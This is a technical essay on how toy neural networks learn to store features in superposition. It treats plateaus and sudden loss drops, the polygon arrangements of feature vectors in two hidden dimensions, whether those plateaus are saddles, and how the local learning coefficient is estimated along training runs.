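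The newcomer's own output starts to follow its feature, which lowers the loss by 2ε²v, where v is the variance of a feature. The same output also picks up interference from the stored feature, which adds ε²v back. At the stored feature's output, the newcomer's interference is negative. The ReLU removes it whenever the stored feature is off, so it causes an error only if both features are on, and adds just ε²p²/3. To leading order, the loss changes by

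−ε²(v − p²/3)

In a linear model, interference at the stored feature's output would add the full ε²v to the loss, exactly cancelling the gain. With the ReLU, the new feature's vector grows as long as v > p²/3, that is, when p < 4/7. This is also the threshold below which a finished antipodal pair has lower loss than dropping one of its two features, so in this setting the small first step lowers the loss whenever the finished pair is better.

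A new feature that has to share a dimension grows at the exponential rate 2(v − p²/3), while a feature with a free dimension grows at the rate 4v. For p = 0.05 the rates are about 0.030 and 0.064, so the sharing feature initially grows a little under half as fast. The calculated rate is the same for every direction that makes no acute angle with any stored vector, so the initial growth doesn't determine which stored feature the new one will end up opposite. In practice, many features can grow together instead of one after another when the data is very sparse, because the ReLU then starts to act while all the vectors are still short.

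Guo and colleagues compare the benefit and harm, for finished vectors, of adding one feature as the antipode of another in a model whose dimensions are all taken. At p = 0.005, a value from one of their main experiments, the benefit is about 200 times the harm.

### Jumps between fixed dimensionalities

Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality D_i of each feature against training time for one model from their experiments on many equally important and equally sparse features. They picked a model that ended with all its features in antipodal pairs, where D_i = 1/2. During training, the dimensionalities of some features jumped from one value to another, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped with these jumps, very slightly at the first and more at the second. The researchers call them "energy level" jumps, after the fixed energies an electron can have in an atom.

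A small example shows why several features have to jump together. Suppose three features form a triangle in a plane, each with D = 2/3, and a fourth feature has no vector. If the fourth enters and the four rearrange into two antipodal pairs, D drops from 2/3 to 1/2 for each of the first three and rises from 0 to 1/2 for the fourth. The total stays at 2. In the trained models that Ivanov and colleagues measured, the D_i add up to nearly r, leaving little room unused. If this also holds during training, one feature can gain a larger share only if others lose some of theirs.

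If two features only swap places, the loss doesn't change, because all features in this experiment are statistically identical. The loss can fall only if the arrangement of features improves. This may be why the two jumps had such different effects on the loss, although Elhage and colleagues did not break the drops down into swaps and improvements.

Ivanov and colleagues offer an explanation for the pauses between jumps. They analyse gradient flow through the eigenvalues of the matrices built from W, and conclude that the arrangements in which the D_i add up to exactly r are stable fixed points. Under exact gradient flow, features that reached such an arrangement would stay there permanently, so stability could explain why features stop at an arrangement but not why they leave it in the middle of training. Either the intermediate arrangements still have some direction in which the loss falls,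 as (1, 0) does in the two-feature example, or noise in the gradient carries the model out of them.

Based on this single run, Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth-looking loss curves of much larger networks are in fact composed of many small jumps by individual features. They did not test this on a larger model. If a thousand features each cause a sudden drop of a thousandth of the total, at scattered times, the sum looks like a smooth curve. But the curve would also look smooth if every feature improved gradually, so it isn't possible to tell which is happening from the shape of the total loss alone.

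### From correlated sets to an octahedron

With three hidden dimensions, the vectors are again visible as points in space. Elhage and colleagues observed a linear phase in a run with two sets of three correlated features. That run went through distinct stages, each of which was visible in the loss curve and corresponded to a simple geometric transformation of the six points.

After the principal-component solution, in which features of the same set tend to point the same way, the vectors split apart. The next stage, labeled C in the figure, varied between runs. In some runs the features went directly into an antiprism, the shape formed by two parallel triangles with one twisted relative to the other, and in others they formed antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues presumed that the route depends on which shape the model is closest to when the preceding stage ends. In the last stage, the features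 formed an octahedron, with each feature pointing opposite one from the other set. Elhage and colleagues call the octahedron a strong attractor, meaning that training tends to end there by different routes.

The octahedron suits these data because the features that interfere are rarely on together. The three features in each set are always on together, but they are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Each antipodal pair combines features from different sets, which are on together with probability p². When both are on, the expected squared error is 1/3, so the total expected squared error for the three pairs is p². If each set instead contained one antipodal pair and the two leftover features formed the third, the total would be 2p/3 + p²/3. At p = 0.05, this is 0.034, about 14 times the octahedron's 0.0025.

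One continuous movement can link the collapsed sets to the octahedron. The vectors of the first set point to the corners of a triangle at height h, and those of the second to the corners of a twisted triangle at height −h, all with length 1. At h = 1, the three vectors of each set coincide, and the two sets point in opposite directions. As h decreases, the vectors in each set spread apart, but each stays exactly opposite one vector of the other set. The inner product between two vectors of the same set is (3h² − 1)/2, which reaches zero at h ≈ 0.58, where the antiprism formed by the two triangles is an octahedron.

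Other experiments by Elhage and colleagues fit the same pattern. Trained models place correlated features at right angles if there is room, side by side if there is less, and merge them into their principal component when space is tighter still. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, very sparse data gave a hexagon in which the members of each pair were neighbours. As the data became denser, the pairs collapsed one after another until only a principal-component solution remained. In the octahedron run, vectors that started merged separated during training, much as they do from one finished model to the next when the models are trained on sparser data.

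Elhage and colleagues compare this splitting of vectors with earlier work on hierarchical data, in which the internal vectors of both nonlinear and deep linear networks split in a very similar way. The earlier study tracked which vectors branch off from which, not the shapes they form. Elhage and colleagues thought its theoretical analysis could probably be extended to the toy model.

These findings rest on little data. Elhage and colleagues showed the jumps in one model. They plotted one path for the octahedron and mentioned a few alternatives, without counting how often each occurred. The shapes also depend on the training objective. Shi and colleagues cite work in which a quadratic objective produced one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms several small polytopes. They also point out that the known geometric bounds limit which arrangements are possible but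 don't predict which one training produces.

Feature vectors that overlap only because training is unfinished can also be mistaken for lasting superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports on toy models with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 steps, about 8% of the features counted as superposed when each feature was absent 95% of the time, and about 82% when each was absent 99% of the time. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. Rare features appear in few batches, so they receive few useful gradients. Under the linear growth law, a feature with p = 0.01 learns about five times more slowly than one with p = 0.05.

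### A staircase that starts without a linear phase

Plateaus followed by sudden drops also occur in autoencoders that have no linear phase. In *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024) studied a model in which each of r hidden units outputs only the sign of a weighted sum of the c inputs. A second, linear layer reconstructs the inputs from these signs. The researchers chose the sign function because it ignores the size of its input, so shrinking the encoder weights does not change the output. In the toy model, by contrast, small weights make the ReLU irrelevant at first.

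In the staircase experiment, each input is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes the value 1/√p or −1/√p with equal probability, so its variance is 1 for every p. The experiment used c = r = 200 and p = 0.8. The mean squared error per input quickly fell to about 0.36, stayed there for a while, and then dropped to about 0.2.

The two levels correspond to two kinds of solution. In one, the encoder is a random rotation, and every hidden unit mixes all the inputs. In the other, each hidden unit is dedicated to a single input. Kögler and colleagues calculated the errors of both:

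- random rotation: 1 − (2/π)(r/c)
- dedicated units: 1 − p(r/c)

The first formula doesn't contain p because a unit that mixes all the inputs receives a weighted sum of many independent values, which is close to normally distributed whether or not the individual inputs are sparse. A dedicated unit receives only one input, and the sign of that input is more informative if the input is rarely zero. Dedicated units have the lower error when p exceeds 2/π (about 0.64). In the experiments, SGD ended with dedicated units above this value and with a random rotation below it. The plateau grew longer as p fell toward this value. Kögler and colleagues suggest that the random zeros in the data make the gradient noisier, which makes the direction off the plateau harder to find. They leave the length of the plateau as an open problem.

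The second step never happens when the nonzero values follow a normal distribution, because the random rotation then has the lower error at every level of sparsity. For this case, Kögler and colleagues proved that, in the limit of large c with r/c fixed below 1, gradient descent follows the same path as it would on data with no zeros. The encoder's directions stay close to their random starting values, and only their strengths change. The proof applies to a version of training that solves for the best decoder at each step and rescales the encoder's rows to length 1.

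Adding a nonlinear function after the decoder makes the model slightly more like the toy model, which has a ReLU there. With a trainable function, the error was lower, the critical value moved to about 0.67, and a run at p = 0.9 again showed a staircase.

As in the toy model, sparser data favour shared hidden units and denser data favour dedicated ones. But the staircase runs had as many hidden units as inputs, so each input could have had its own unit. In those runs the drop marks a change from mixed to dedicated units, whereas in the two-feature example it comes when a second feature enters a dimension already in use. The staircase results therefore support the general claim that training can pause at one arrangement and then move suddenly to another, but they are not evidence about how extra features enter.

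### Where entry stops in large models

The narrow models that Guo and colleagues trained left some of their 10,000 equal features with vectors close to zero. One might have expected every feature to enter if the first extra feature helps 200 times more than it hurts. Within each group, stored or dropped, the features had nearly equal vector lengths and nearly equal biases.

Entry stops because interference adds up. The benefit of storing one more feature stays the same however many are already stored, but the new vector overlaps with more and more others. If a model stores k features with vectors of equal length, the average squared cosine between two of them cannot be smaller than

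(k − r) / (r(k − 1))

This is the Welch bound, which is close to 1/r when k is much larger than r. Each active feature then adds a little noise to every other output, and the total noise grows with the number of stored features that are active at once. Guo and colleagues treated this noise as normally distributed and calculated the loss for every possible k. In a narrow model, the loss is lowest at some k between r and c, and storing more features beyond that point increases it. As r increases, the best k rises until it reaches c.

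Guo and colleagues counted the stored features in trained models with the formula (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴, which equals k if k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero. The count matched the prediction well, and the number of stored features per dimension peaked near the width at which the two groups merged. With an average of 50 active features per input, their scaling rule E log(c/E) puts that width at around 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor of order one. The count rises to c without a jump, so they call the change a continuous phase transition. This transition is seen by comparing models of different widths, each at the end of its training.

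They also trained models on features whose frequencies fell as a power of their rank. Wider models stored more features, starting with the most frequent. The threshold width increased, but the loss was lower than for equally frequent features with the same average activity. Frequent features took up a larger share of the hidden space and received less interference. They therefore needed less filtering, and had shorter vectors and less negative biases than rare stored features.

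This order resembles the order of learning in the linear phase, where frequent features also come first, but it is an order across model widths, not over training time. Guo and colleagues trained each model for 30,000 steps and analysed the result without tracking the vectors during training. When all features are identical, nothing in the data favours storing one over another, so the random starting weights or the noise in SGD must determine which are stored. It remains an open question when in training this is determined, and whether the dropped features never grew or grew at first and then shrank.

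## Two hidden dimensions: the polygons at which training pauses

With two hidden dimensions, each feature vector can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, so we can see which arrow moves each time the loss drops. Chen and colleagues studied this case in the high-sparsity limit, mostly with c = 6. Their exact formula for the population loss gives the height of each plateau and can be used to test whether the plateaus lie at saddles.

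### The loss as a formula

When feature j is active with the value x, output i equals ReLU(W_i·W_j x + b_i). Averaging its squared error over x takes only a simple integral, because the ReLU does no more than change the range of x that counts. Chen and colleagues write the result as

L = H/(3c)

H has one term for each pair of an output i and an active feature j. Each term is three times the average squared error of output i when feature j is active. In the table, s stands for ‖W_i‖², g for W_i·W_j and b for b_i.

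| Active feature | Condition | Term in H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| i itself | b > 0 | (1 − s)² − 3(1 − s)b + 3b² |
| i itself | −s ≤ b ≤ 0, s > 0 | the same, plus b³/s² + b³/s |
| i itself | output always zero | 1 |
| another | b > 0, g ≥ −b | g² + 3gb + 3b² |
| another | b > 0, g < −b | −b³/g |
| another | b ≤ 0, g > −b | (g + b)³/g |
| another | b ≤ 0, g ≤ −b | 0 |

The first three rows measure how badly output i reconstructs its own feature. In the first row, the output is a straight line in x with slope s and offset b, and the error is its distance from the ideal line. The cubic terms in the second row correct for small values of x, where a negative bias makes the output zero. An output that is always zero misses its feature completely, which adds 1 to H because the average of x² is 1/3.

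The last four rows measure interference. A positive bias produces a false signal even when g is zero. If g is negative enough, the ReLU cuts this signal off for larger x, leaving only the small term −b³/g. A negative bias removes all interference up to a strength of −b.

Two arrangements are simple enough to work out by hand. In the first, four features have vectors of length 1 at right angles, like the arms of a plus sign, and biases of zero. The model reconstructs these four features perfectly, and they don't interfere with each other because the products g between their vectors are 0 or −1. The other two features have no vector and a negative bias. Each adds 1 to H, so H = 2 and the loss is 2/18, or 0.1111.

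In the second arrangement, one of the two missing features has a positive bias b instead. That feature's own term is 1 − 3b + 3b², and each of the five other features adds 3b² at the same output, for a total of 1 − 3b + 18b². The total reaches its minimum of 0.875 when b is 1/12, the feature's average value. H falls to 1.875 and the loss to 1.875/18, or 0.1042.

### The catalogue of polygons

Chen and colleagues define a k-gon as a point at which k feature vectors of equal length form a regular polygon and share the same bias, while the other features have no vector and a negative bias. They proved that such points are critical for k from 4 to 8. The arrangement with a loss of 0.1111 is the 4-gon. For c = 6, the values are:

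| Shape | Length | Bias | H | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-gon | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1111 |
| 5-gon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 1.237 | 0.0687 |
| 6-gon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.867 | 0.0482 |

The 4-gon is the largest polygon without positive interference, because a plane can hold at most four vectors with no acute angle between any two of them. Larger polygons have positive interference, which is why their biases are negative. In the 5-gon, a feature with value 1 produces an output of 1.09 and a false signal of 0.14 at each neighbour, and values below 0.21 produce no output. In the 6-gon, the output is 1.13, the false signals are 0.25, and values below 0.35 produce no output.

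Each extra corner makes the others less accurate. A sixth corner removes the 1 that the missing feature contributed to H, but adds 0.63 in reconstruction error and interference. A seventh adds 0.88, and an eighth adds 1.02, which is more than the 1 it removes. With c = 8, the 7-gon therefore has a slightly lower loss than the 8-gon, 0.1145 against 0.1155. Chen and colleagues also searched for regular polygons that use all c features for larger c, and found none for any c between 9 and 203 that is not a multiple of 4.

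Each plus sign in a polygon's label stands for a feature with no vector and a positive bias of 1/(2c), which is 1/12 for c = 6. The second arrangement worked out above is therefore the 4⁺-gon. The 5⁺-gon has a loss of 0.0618.

A minus sign stands for a corner with such a negative bias that its output is always zero. The feature is lost, although its vector may still be there, with any squared length below −b_i. Only 4-gons have such silenced corners. For c = 6, each plus lowers H by 1/8 and each minus raises it by 1, so the loss of a labelled 4-gon is

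L = (2 + number of minuses − (number of pluses)/8) / 18

A 4-gon can have zero to two pluses and zero to four minuses, which makes 15 combinations. The 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon bring the total to 18 families. The 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, for example, has H = 2.75 and a loss of 0.1528.

The triangle has no label of its own because it belongs to the same flat region as the 4⁻-gon. H stays at 3 as the silenced vector shrinks to zero and the three remaining vectors then spread from right angles to 120° without interfering. The 5-gon can also look irregular, since its sixth feature may still have a short vector that does not affect the loss.

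Nobody has proved that the list is complete. According to *Growth and form in a toy model of superposition*, an essay on these results, the list probably lacks many high-loss critical points but contains all the important ones.

*Phase transitions in Stochastic Gradient Descent, from a High-dimensional Data Visualisation Perspective* (Cook, 2025) suggests another way to picture the polygons. The data lie along six perpendicular axes, and W projects them onto a plane. Each feature vector is the projection of one axis, and the loss should drop when a feature vector of zero length grows out from the centre. Cook's projections have a fixed overall scale, so they reproduce the angles of the polygons but not the lengths in the table.

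### What training did

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model from 30 random seeds on 1,000 examples. Every run started at a 4-gon with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. They used SGD with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005 for 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps. Eight of the 30 runs made at least one transition. The losses below follow from the formula.

| Runs | Path | Loss at each plateau |
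| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 | 0.153, 0.104, 0.069 |
| 3 | 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104, 0.069 |
| 1 | 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.264, 0.215, 0.167 |
| 1 | 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.208, 0.160, 0.111 |
| 1 | 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160, 0.111 |
| 1 | 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271, 0.222 |

The second experiment consisted of 400 runs of 5,000 epochs, again on 1,000 examples. These runs started from random samples of the Bayesian posterior at n = 100, which made their starting points much more varied. They still spent most of their time on plateaus whose losses matched those of the catalogued points. This is better evidence for the importance of the polygons than the first experiment, whose runs started at a polygon. Chen and colleagues also list a transition 5 → 5⁺. None of the eight runs above contains it, so it presumably comes from the second experiment. In both experiments, points with lower loss generally had higher estimated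 complexity.

The run 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 shows both ways a feature can gain a vector. At the start, three features each have a vector of length 1 and a bias of 0. A fourth feature is the silenced corner, and the last two each have no vector and a bias of 1/12.

1. At the first drop, one of the two features with positive bias grows a vector in the direction of the silenced corner. It reaches length 1 and its bias falls to zero, which completes the square. The silenced feature remains lost, and one feature with a positive bias is left over.
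2. At the second drop, that last feature grows a vector between two corners. The four older vectors turn to make room until all five are 72° apart. Their lengths increase from 1 to 1.17, and all five biases settle at −0.282.

Seven of the eleven transitions in the table are between 4-gons. Each removes exactly one plus and one minus, lowering H by 7/8 and the loss by 0.049. All seven are versions of the first step, in which a feature with a positive bias takes the place of a silenced corner. The other four transitions are all 4⁺ → 5.

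All eight runs ended at a point without a plus sign, and the formula shows why. An output that is zero for every input passes no gradient back, so neither the slope of the loss nor the noise from random batches can make it active again. A feature with a positive bias still has an active output, so it can start to grow a vector. Once no such features remain, the model is stuck, even at a loss as high as 0.222.

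The same reasoning explains why Chen and colleagues never saw the transition 5 → 6, although it would lower the loss by 0.021. They proved that near a 5-gon, H does not depend on the sixth feature's vector or bias, so the gradient for both is zero and training leaves them unchanged. They suggest that the transition may occur with a low probability per step. With small steps, however, it can't start while the sixth output is off for every input. The transition 5 → 5⁺ must likewise have started from a state where the sixth output still responded to some inputs.

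### Are the plateaus saddles?

The staircase in the toy model looks like the saddle-to-saddle dynamics of linear networks, but a plateau can also form in a shallow minimum if something later pushes the weights out of it. No general theorem shows which explanation is correct. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes establishing saddle-to-saddle dynamics for the full course of training as an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

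The usual test for classifying a critical point uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. As *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) explains, the point is a minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and others negative. Zero eigenvalues can mean that a connected set of points has the same loss, like the bottom of a gutter. The toy model's Hessian always has at least one zero eigenvalue, because rotating the plane doesn't change the loss.

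A training run that reaches one of the larger polygons has arrived at a local minimum, not a saddle. Chen and colleagues found that all Hessian eigenvalues at the 5⁺-gon are positive except the one due to rotation. The 5-gon and 6-gon are also minima, apart from directions in which the loss is exactly flat.

The test doesn't work for 4-gons because neighbouring corners have an inner product of exactly zero, where the ReLU has its kink. H still has a gradient there, but its curvature depends on the direction of approach, so no single Hessian exists. One has to calculate the change in H directly.

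#### Squares with a silenced corner

Take the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, with live corners W_1, W_2 and W_3 pointing right, up and left. The silenced corner W_4 points down and has length l. Feature 5 has a bias of 1/12 and no vector. If it now gets a vector of tiny length ε, the largest change in H is

3b_5 W_5·(W_1 + W_2 + W_3 + W_4)

The left and right vectors cancel, and the sum in brackets points up with length 1 − l. If W_5 points down, H therefore changes by −(1 − l)ε/4.

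When l is below 1, the loss falls in proportion to ε, so the gradient isn't zero. Chen and colleagues nevertheless list these points as critical for any permitted l. Their calculation for the 5⁺-gon relies on the five vectors cancelling, and here the vectors cancel only if l = 1. The slope of the loss is small, at most 0.014 per unit of length, so training still slows down a lot.

When l = 1, the gradient is zero but the point is a saddle. The silenced vector can shrink without changing the loss, and once it has shrunk at all, growing W_5 lowers the loss. So the first drop in the example run fits the saddle-to-saddle picture, if points near a saddle count as saddles.

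Chen and colleagues' method for estimating complexity provides separate evidence that high-loss 4-gons are easy to leave. The method runs a noisy form of gradient descent around a point, and runs that started at these 4-gons often moved to a lower loss. To keep most runs nearby, Chen and colleagues had to use steps up to 100 times smaller than for the 5-gon.

#### The 4⁺-gon

The transition 4⁺ → 5 is different, and it is the only observed transition that adds a corner to the polygon. At the 4⁺-gon, the terms proportional to ε from the four corners cancel, leaving four terms proportional to ε².

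| Effect of a fifth vector of length ε | Change in H |
| --- | --- |
| Output 5 follows its own feature | −2ε² |
| Output 5 already has a positive bias, which reduces the benefit | +ε²/4 |
| Output 5 picks up interference from the four corners | +2ε² |
| The corners pick up interference from feature 5 | +ε² |
| Total | +5ε²/4 |

The loss rises whichever direction W_5 takes. The interference from the corners is enough to cancel the main benefit, because each axis of the plane already holds two vectors. If each axis held only one, as in the earlier calculation for a feature entering a full hidden space, this interference would be ε² instead of 2ε². The new vector could then also point away from both stored vectors, which would remove the last term.

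The ReLU doesn't help at first because output 5 has a bias of 1/12. While ε is below 1/12, the output stays positive for every input, so the ReLU passes on negative interference as well as positive. The ReLU can remove the error only once the vector is long enough to push the output below zero.

Chen and colleagues' formula for the neighbourhood of a 4⁺-gon contains exactly these terms. They use it to show that the point is critical, but don't determine whether it is a minimum or a saddle. The table doesn't settle this either, because it changes only W_5. If the other vectors and biases also adjust to minimise the loss, the coefficient drops from 1.25 to between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the direction of W_5. It stays positive, so the 4⁺-gon is a shallow local minimum of the population loss.

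#### Getting over the barrier

The minimum is very shallow. W_5 can grow midway between two corners while they move apart and the other weights shift to reduce interference. Along one such path, H rises by less than 0.006, peaks when W_5 has a length of about 0.18, and is below its starting value by the time the length reaches 0.28. The barrier in the loss is about 0.0003, less than a hundredth of the drop to the 5-gon.

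Gradient noise is too weak at this point to carry the weights across. The four corners reconstruct their features perfectly, so the only source of noise is output 5, which is 1/12 when it should be zero. With a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005, this noise moves each coordinate of W_5 by only about 0.002 to 0.004 around zero. Both this movement and the noise of 0.01 that Chen and colleagues added to the starting weights are much smaller than 0.18.

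The training data are a more likely explanation. The calculation uses the population loss, in which all features are equally common, but the runs followed the loss on 1,000 random examples. Each feature appears about 167 times, give or take 12, and its values vary too, so the effects of the four corners on W_5 don't cancel exactly. This typically tilts H by about 0.04ε, or 0.007 at a length of 0.18, which is slightly more than the barrier. If the tilt points in a favourable direction, the barrier can disappear from the training loss. W_5 would then drift slowly away from zero, which would look like a plateau followed by a drop.

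This is an estimate from the formula, and no experiment has tested it. If it is right, 4⁺ → 5 should become rarer with more training examples, because the imbalance between features shrinks as 1/√n. Both experiments used 1,000 examples, so they can't test this. Another test would be to train directly on the population loss, where small perturbations of the 4⁺-gon should die out.

Training can also pause in attracting regions in other networks. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) examines the lines of critical points that appear when a network gains a copy of one of its neurons. Some stretches of these lines attract nearby weights, while others have a direction in which the loss decreases. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari first predicted the attracting stretches for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. In experiments, these stretches were much rarer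 when the neurons had biases.

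## The local learning coefficient: complexity measured along the training path

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures complexity using only the loss around a given setting of the weights. Counting stored features can also be used to compare the complexity of squares, pentagons and hexagons of feature vectors, but it requires knowing what the features are. Counting the hidden dimensions in use can't separate these arrangements, because all three use both dimensions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted λ from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Theorists of saddle-to-saddle dynamics have had to devise a new complexity measure for each case, and Lau and colleagues hope the theory behind λ can offer a more unified approach.

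### Complexity as a rate of shrinking

Take a local minimum w* and a small ball of weights around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is less than ε above its value at w*. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ A ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1)

where A is a constant and m is a whole number. In the simplest cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out. A small λ means that many nearby settings do almost as well as w*, so it takes little information to pick out one of them. Each time the tolerance ε halves, specifying a good enough setting takes λ more bits.

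At an ordinary minimum with d parameters, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. The weights with an excess loss below ε fill an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. If the minimum is a flat surface, the loss rises in only k directions and stays constant in the others, so only k widths shrink with ε and λ = k/2.

The model with two features, one hidden dimension and no biases has both kinds of minimum. In its flat valley, only one direction raises the loss, so λ = 1/2. At the antipodal pair (1, −1), both directions raise the loss, so λ = 1. For a disc of radius 0.1 around each minimum, the table gives the fraction of the area where the excess loss is below ε.

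| ε | Flat valley | Antipodal pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 6.4% | 0.25% |
| 0.000001 | 0.64% | 0.0025% |

When ε falls by a factor of 100, the share falls by a factor of 10 in the valley and by a factor of 100 at the pair. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes the shares but not these factors.

Counting directions no longer works if the loss rises more slowly than a square. For the loss u²v⁴, which is zero along both axes, Lau and colleagues give λ = 1/4 at the origin. Away from the origin, the loss rises like u² near the line u = 0, giving λ = 1/2, and like v⁴ near the line v = 0, giving λ = 1/4. The smaller exponent determines λ at the origin because, for small ε, it corresponds to the larger volume. For the same reason, enlarging the ball can lower λ but never raise it, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out. For example, a small ball around (0, 0.5) gives 1/2, and one large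 enough to reach the line v = 0 gives 1/4.

Lau and colleagues also proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Curvature does not, since measuring a weight in units ten times smaller reduces the curvature of the loss in that weight by a factor of 100.

### Counting directions at the polygons

With c = 6 and r = 2, the toy model has 18 parameters. At the 6-gon, only a rotation of the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged. The other 17 directions raise it, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth feature's short vector and negative bias can also change without affecting the loss, as long as its output stays off and its vector doesn't disturb the corners. These three extra free parameters leave 14 directions that raise the loss, so λ = 7. Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon fixes the three parameters and raises λ by 3/2.

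Chen and colleagues derived both values. They also derived λ = 8.5 for the 5⁺-gon, where the sixth feature's vector must be zero and its bias must equal 1/12. For the 7-gon and 8-gon, they found λ = 10 and λ = 11.5, respectively. In general, a k-gon with five to eight corners has λ = (3k − 1)/2, however many features it leaves out.

The 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon have the same λ, although the 5⁺-gon stores five features and the 6-gon stores six. λ depends on how many parameters the loss constrains, and keeping an unused output at its average value constrains as many parameters as storing a feature does.

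The coefficient is harder to calculate for squares because they lie on the ReLU's kink. With c = 4, Chen and colleagues obtained values of 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on which side they approached the square from. They did not derive a value for c = 6, but the volume definition doesn't need second derivatives, so the formula for H still gives one.

Changing the length or bias of any of the four corners raises the loss. Changing the angles between them does too. The angles add up to 360°, so one can widen only if another narrows, and a narrower angle causes positive interference. A negative bias could cancel this interference, but it would itself raise the loss. In each case the loss rises as the square of the change. The four lengths, four biases and three independent angles give 11 such directions, and each adds 1/2 to λ, so λ = 5.5 when c = 4.

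With c = 6, two other features have no vector. If one of them gets a short vector, it points within 45° of some corner. That corner's bias is zero, so the interference changes its output and raises the loss. The two vectors therefore add four directions, for a total of 15, while the two features' negative biases remain free. At the 4⁺-gon, one of those biases has to be 1/12, raising the total to 16.

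| Point | Changes that leave the loss the same | Directions that raise it | λ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-gon | rotation, two biases | 15 | 7.5 | 0.1111 |
| 4⁺-gon | rotation, one bias | 16 | 8 | 0.1042 |
| 5-gon | rotation, one vector, one bias | 14 | 7 | 0.0687 |
| 5⁺-gon | rotation | 17 | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| 6-gon | rotation | 17 | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

By this calculation, the transition 4⁺ → 5 lowers λ from 8 to 7, even though it adds a corner. The negative biases at the corners of the 5-gon absorb the interference from a short sixth vector, which the corners of a square cannot do.

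### How to estimate λ

Exact values of λ are available for only a few models, so Lau and colleagues designed an estimator. It samples weights around w* and measures how much the loss rises on average. In the formula below, n is the number of training examples and L_n is the average loss on them.

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the loss L_n(w*).
2. Take a noisy gradient step: w ← w − (δ/2)[nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √δ ξ. Here δ is the step size, β is 1/ln n, and ξ is a fresh random number for each weight, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise spreads them out.
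3. Repeat this many times, discard the early steps and record the loss at each of the others.
4. Subtract the starting loss from the average recorded loss and multiply the result by nβ.

The last step gives the estimate

λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w_t) − L_n(w*))

The factor nβ follows from the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the volume with an excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). If we ignore the pull towards w*, the sampler visits a setting with excess loss ε with a probability proportional to e^(−nβε). The average excess loss, weighted by both factors, is λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. At an ordinary minimum, each direction that raises the loss contributes 1/2 to λ. Lau and colleagues reach the same formula through the free energy, which Bayesian statisticians use to compare models.

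The noisy step is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It can use small batches of data, so each sample takes about as much compute as one step of ordinary training. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. The estimates matched well with the exact learning coefficients Miki Aoyagi had derived for these networks.

Researchers also computed λ̂, an estimate of the local learning coefficient λ, for ResNet18, an image classifier. Most training runs reached a loss of zero, so they could not be distinguished by loss. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower λ̂ and better accuracy on test images. Nobody knows the true λ of such a network, so λ̂ is only useful for comparing similar runs.

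### The opposing staircases

Chen and colleagues estimated λ every 30 epochs along their training runs. They used all 1,000 training examples at every sampling step, with δ = 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 steps per estimate, and smoothed the curve over six neighbouring estimates. In each of the eight runs that made a transition, the estimate λ̂ jumped whenever the loss dropped.

They also estimated λ separately at each catalogued point, this time with n = 5,000, γ = 0.1, 10,000 steps and a step size adjusted for each point. The table lists the results for the transitions seen in training.

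| Transition | Loss | λ̂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7.7 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7.7 → 9.9 |

The estimate rises at all eight transitions. The first two rises are much smaller than the standard deviation across repeated sampling runs, which was about 0.7 to 1 at these points.

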